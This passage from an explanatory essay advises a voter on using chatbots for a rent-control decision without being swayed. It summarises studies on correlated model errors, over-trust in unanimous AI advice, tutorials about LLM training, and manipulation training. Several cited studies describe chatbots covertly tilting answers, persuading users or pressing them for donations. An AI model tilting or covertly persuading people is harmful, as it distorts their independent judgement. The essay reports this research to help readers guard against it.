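> 0.8 + 0.2/3 = 0.87

and averaging removes only 13%. The typical size of the error is the square root of the variance, so it falls by about 7%. Three such models are worth 1/0.87, or about 1.15, independent ones. Adding more hardly helps, because the ratio can never fall below 0.8, even with a thousand models.

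The shared lean *b* doesn't appear in the formula. If every model leans one point to the left, their average does too. Someone who asks three chatbots and gets three similar answers may therefore become more confident without their view leaning any less.

The value of 0.8 is illustrative, but it is close to one measured figure. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the outcomes of 568 yes-or-no questions from a forecasting website. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. All three also overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 12, 7 and 14 percentage points, so their average was still 11 points too high. Part of the correlation comes from the events themselves, since a surprise makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. But people face surprises too, and Spiro cites earlier work that puts the correlation between human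 forecasters' errors at only 0.1 to 0.3. At 0.2, averaging three people's forecasts would cut the variance by more than half.

These were older models and the questions weren't about party politics, but newer models may be no more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. When two models both answered a question wrongly on one multiple-choice set, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, where random choice would give 33%. More accurate models agreed on their mistakes more often, even when they came from different developers. After the researchers allowed for other similarities, models from the same company agreed only about 2 percentage points more often on that set and 7 points more on another, so switching developers helps only a little.

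Switching to a model from another country may not help on a subject like rent control either. In the Washington Post's test, China's DeepSeek was nearly as one-sided as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the most balanced model, Gemini, was American. A Chinese model is more likely to be useful on subjects that Western and Chinese models have described differently, such as dissidents. For the ballot measure, the tenant would do better to pick a model that has behaved differently from her usual one in tests.

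People also seem to give too much weight to unanimity. In Tsuchiya and Baba's *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), 260 people each made 50 predictions with advice from one, three or five AI systems. One task was to predict whether a person with a given job and education earned more than $50,000. The systems were simple statistical models, each right 70% of the time, with explanations written by GPT-4o. Three advisers raised accuracy on the income task from 70.6% to 73.7% and helped about as much on a second task, but did not help significantly on a third. Using five advisers was no better than using three.

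More worryingly, people who started with the right answer on the income task kept it 21% of the time when all three of their advisers agreed on the wrong answer. When two advisers were wrong and the third disagreed with them, people kept it 60% of the time. The other two tasks showed the same pattern, but less strongly.

So the tenant should use the second model to look for disagreement and ignore agreement she could have predicted. If one chatbot writes that builders hardly respond to rent caps and the other writes that they respond strongly, she should check that claim next.

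### Write the conclusion with the chat closed

Finally, she closes every chat, waits until the next day if she can, and writes a few sentences on how she will vote and why. The autocomplete experiments are one reason not to write with a model's text in view. Zhi and colleagues also found that direct copying was rare, but that between 75% and 94% of people who had 30 minutes and access to the model wrote essays that overlapped with its wording. None of this research tested closing the chat, so the support for this step is indirect.

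Then she compares the new note with the old one. Perhaps she is now 55% sure of voting yes. She found that the cap exempts new buildings, which eased her worry about newcomers. She also found that landlords elsewhere had sold many of the flats they used to let, which made that worry worse. She can name a reason for each change and has read a source for it. If she had dropped to 30% and could say only that the arguments against the cap seemed stronger, she would have good reason to go back to the sources before voting.

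### Does it help to know how models work?

Users might hope to protect their judgement by learning how models come to lean one way. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) built a tutorial in which people act as a language model during training. They predict the next word, imitate example answers, and choose between answers to earn a reward. About half of the 274 participants took the tutorial, and the rest watched a video on the history of AI. Everyone then talked to a chatbot that asked for a charitable donation, tried to get money from them without naming a cause, or recommended hotels, some of them marked as "featured".

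The tutorial lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42%. If 50 in 100 people had given in after the video, about 37 in 100 would have after the tutorial. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from a 4% reduction to a 65% reduction. The hotel task is the closest to a tilt, because the chatbot influenced people through what it put forward, but none of the tasks involved politics. GeekWire's *AI chatbots sway political opinions but education could offer protection* bases its hopeful headline on the experiment with partisan chatbots, which asked people to rate their own knowledge but didn't teach them anything about AI.

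Recognising manipulation is also a different skill from judging whether a claim is true. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes five studies with 7,286 people in which training against emotional manipulation made participants better at identifying it, but no better at telling true from false unless they were also reminded to think about accuracy. The tenant could learn all 38 techniques of covert bias and still not know whether builders respond to rent caps.

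Short warnings have failed with autocomplete but worked in conversations. In a study with 1,500 people on British policy issues, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) also found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive. But the chatbots in those conversations were meant to persuade. An ordinary tilt usually involves no intent to persuade, so there may be none to disclose.

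### What the precautions cost

The full procedure could easily take an hour, which is too long for most questions. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion* found that hidden remarks over two months barely moved opinions, so users don't need to ask a mirror-image question about a passing comment on rents in a chat about moving house. If the tenant had only ten minutes, she could write her note, ask for both cases, and check the one fact that would change her vote.

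Avoiding chatbots altogether has a drawback too, because they explain things well. *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025) tested how much people remember from AI-written history. In the first experiment, 193 people read about the Seattle General Strike in either a summary by GPT-4o or a blog post by experts. GPT-4o's readers did better on a factual quiz by 0.48 standard deviations. The researchers had told the model which facts to include, which may have helped it. A larger second experiment compared GPT-4o with Wikipedia, added the 1968 student protests as a topic, and used questions that a reader of any of the texts could answer. GPT-4o's readers again did better by 0.48 standard deviations.

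If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of GPT-4o's summaries would outscore a randomly chosen reader of Wikipedia about 63% of the time. The benefit held whether or not people knew that AI had written the text, and even when the summaries had a deliberate liberal or conservative slant. The same text can therefore teach people more facts and bias how they interpret them. Since GPT-4o's default summaries had at most a small effect on opinions, a reader who wants to know what happened in Seattle has good reason to accept the risk of slant.

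This seems to contradict the contaminated-water experiment, in which people who had the model from the start remembered less, but the two studies made different comparisons. Karell and colleagues compared finished summaries, and GPT-4o's had shorter sentences and was easier to read. In the other experiment, people could use the model to avoid reading the documents. A chatbot's summary can therefore be better than an encyclopedia's and still be a poor substitute for the study it summarises. Karell and colleagues also tested people straight after reading, so the advantage may not last.

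General distrust can also lead users to reject accurate information. The warnings about bias that DiGiuseppe and Robison tested made people resist accurate corrections, including some about rent control, so a tenant who decided that the chatbot was biased towards landlords might reject something true.

Asking for two sides can do harm on settled questions, such as whether the climate is changing, because it can introduce a false balance that the original answer didn't have. Even in the COVID-19 debates, which helped on average, people with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of sessions. On settled questions, it is better to ask what the evidence shows, how sure the relevant experts are, and where they published that evidence.
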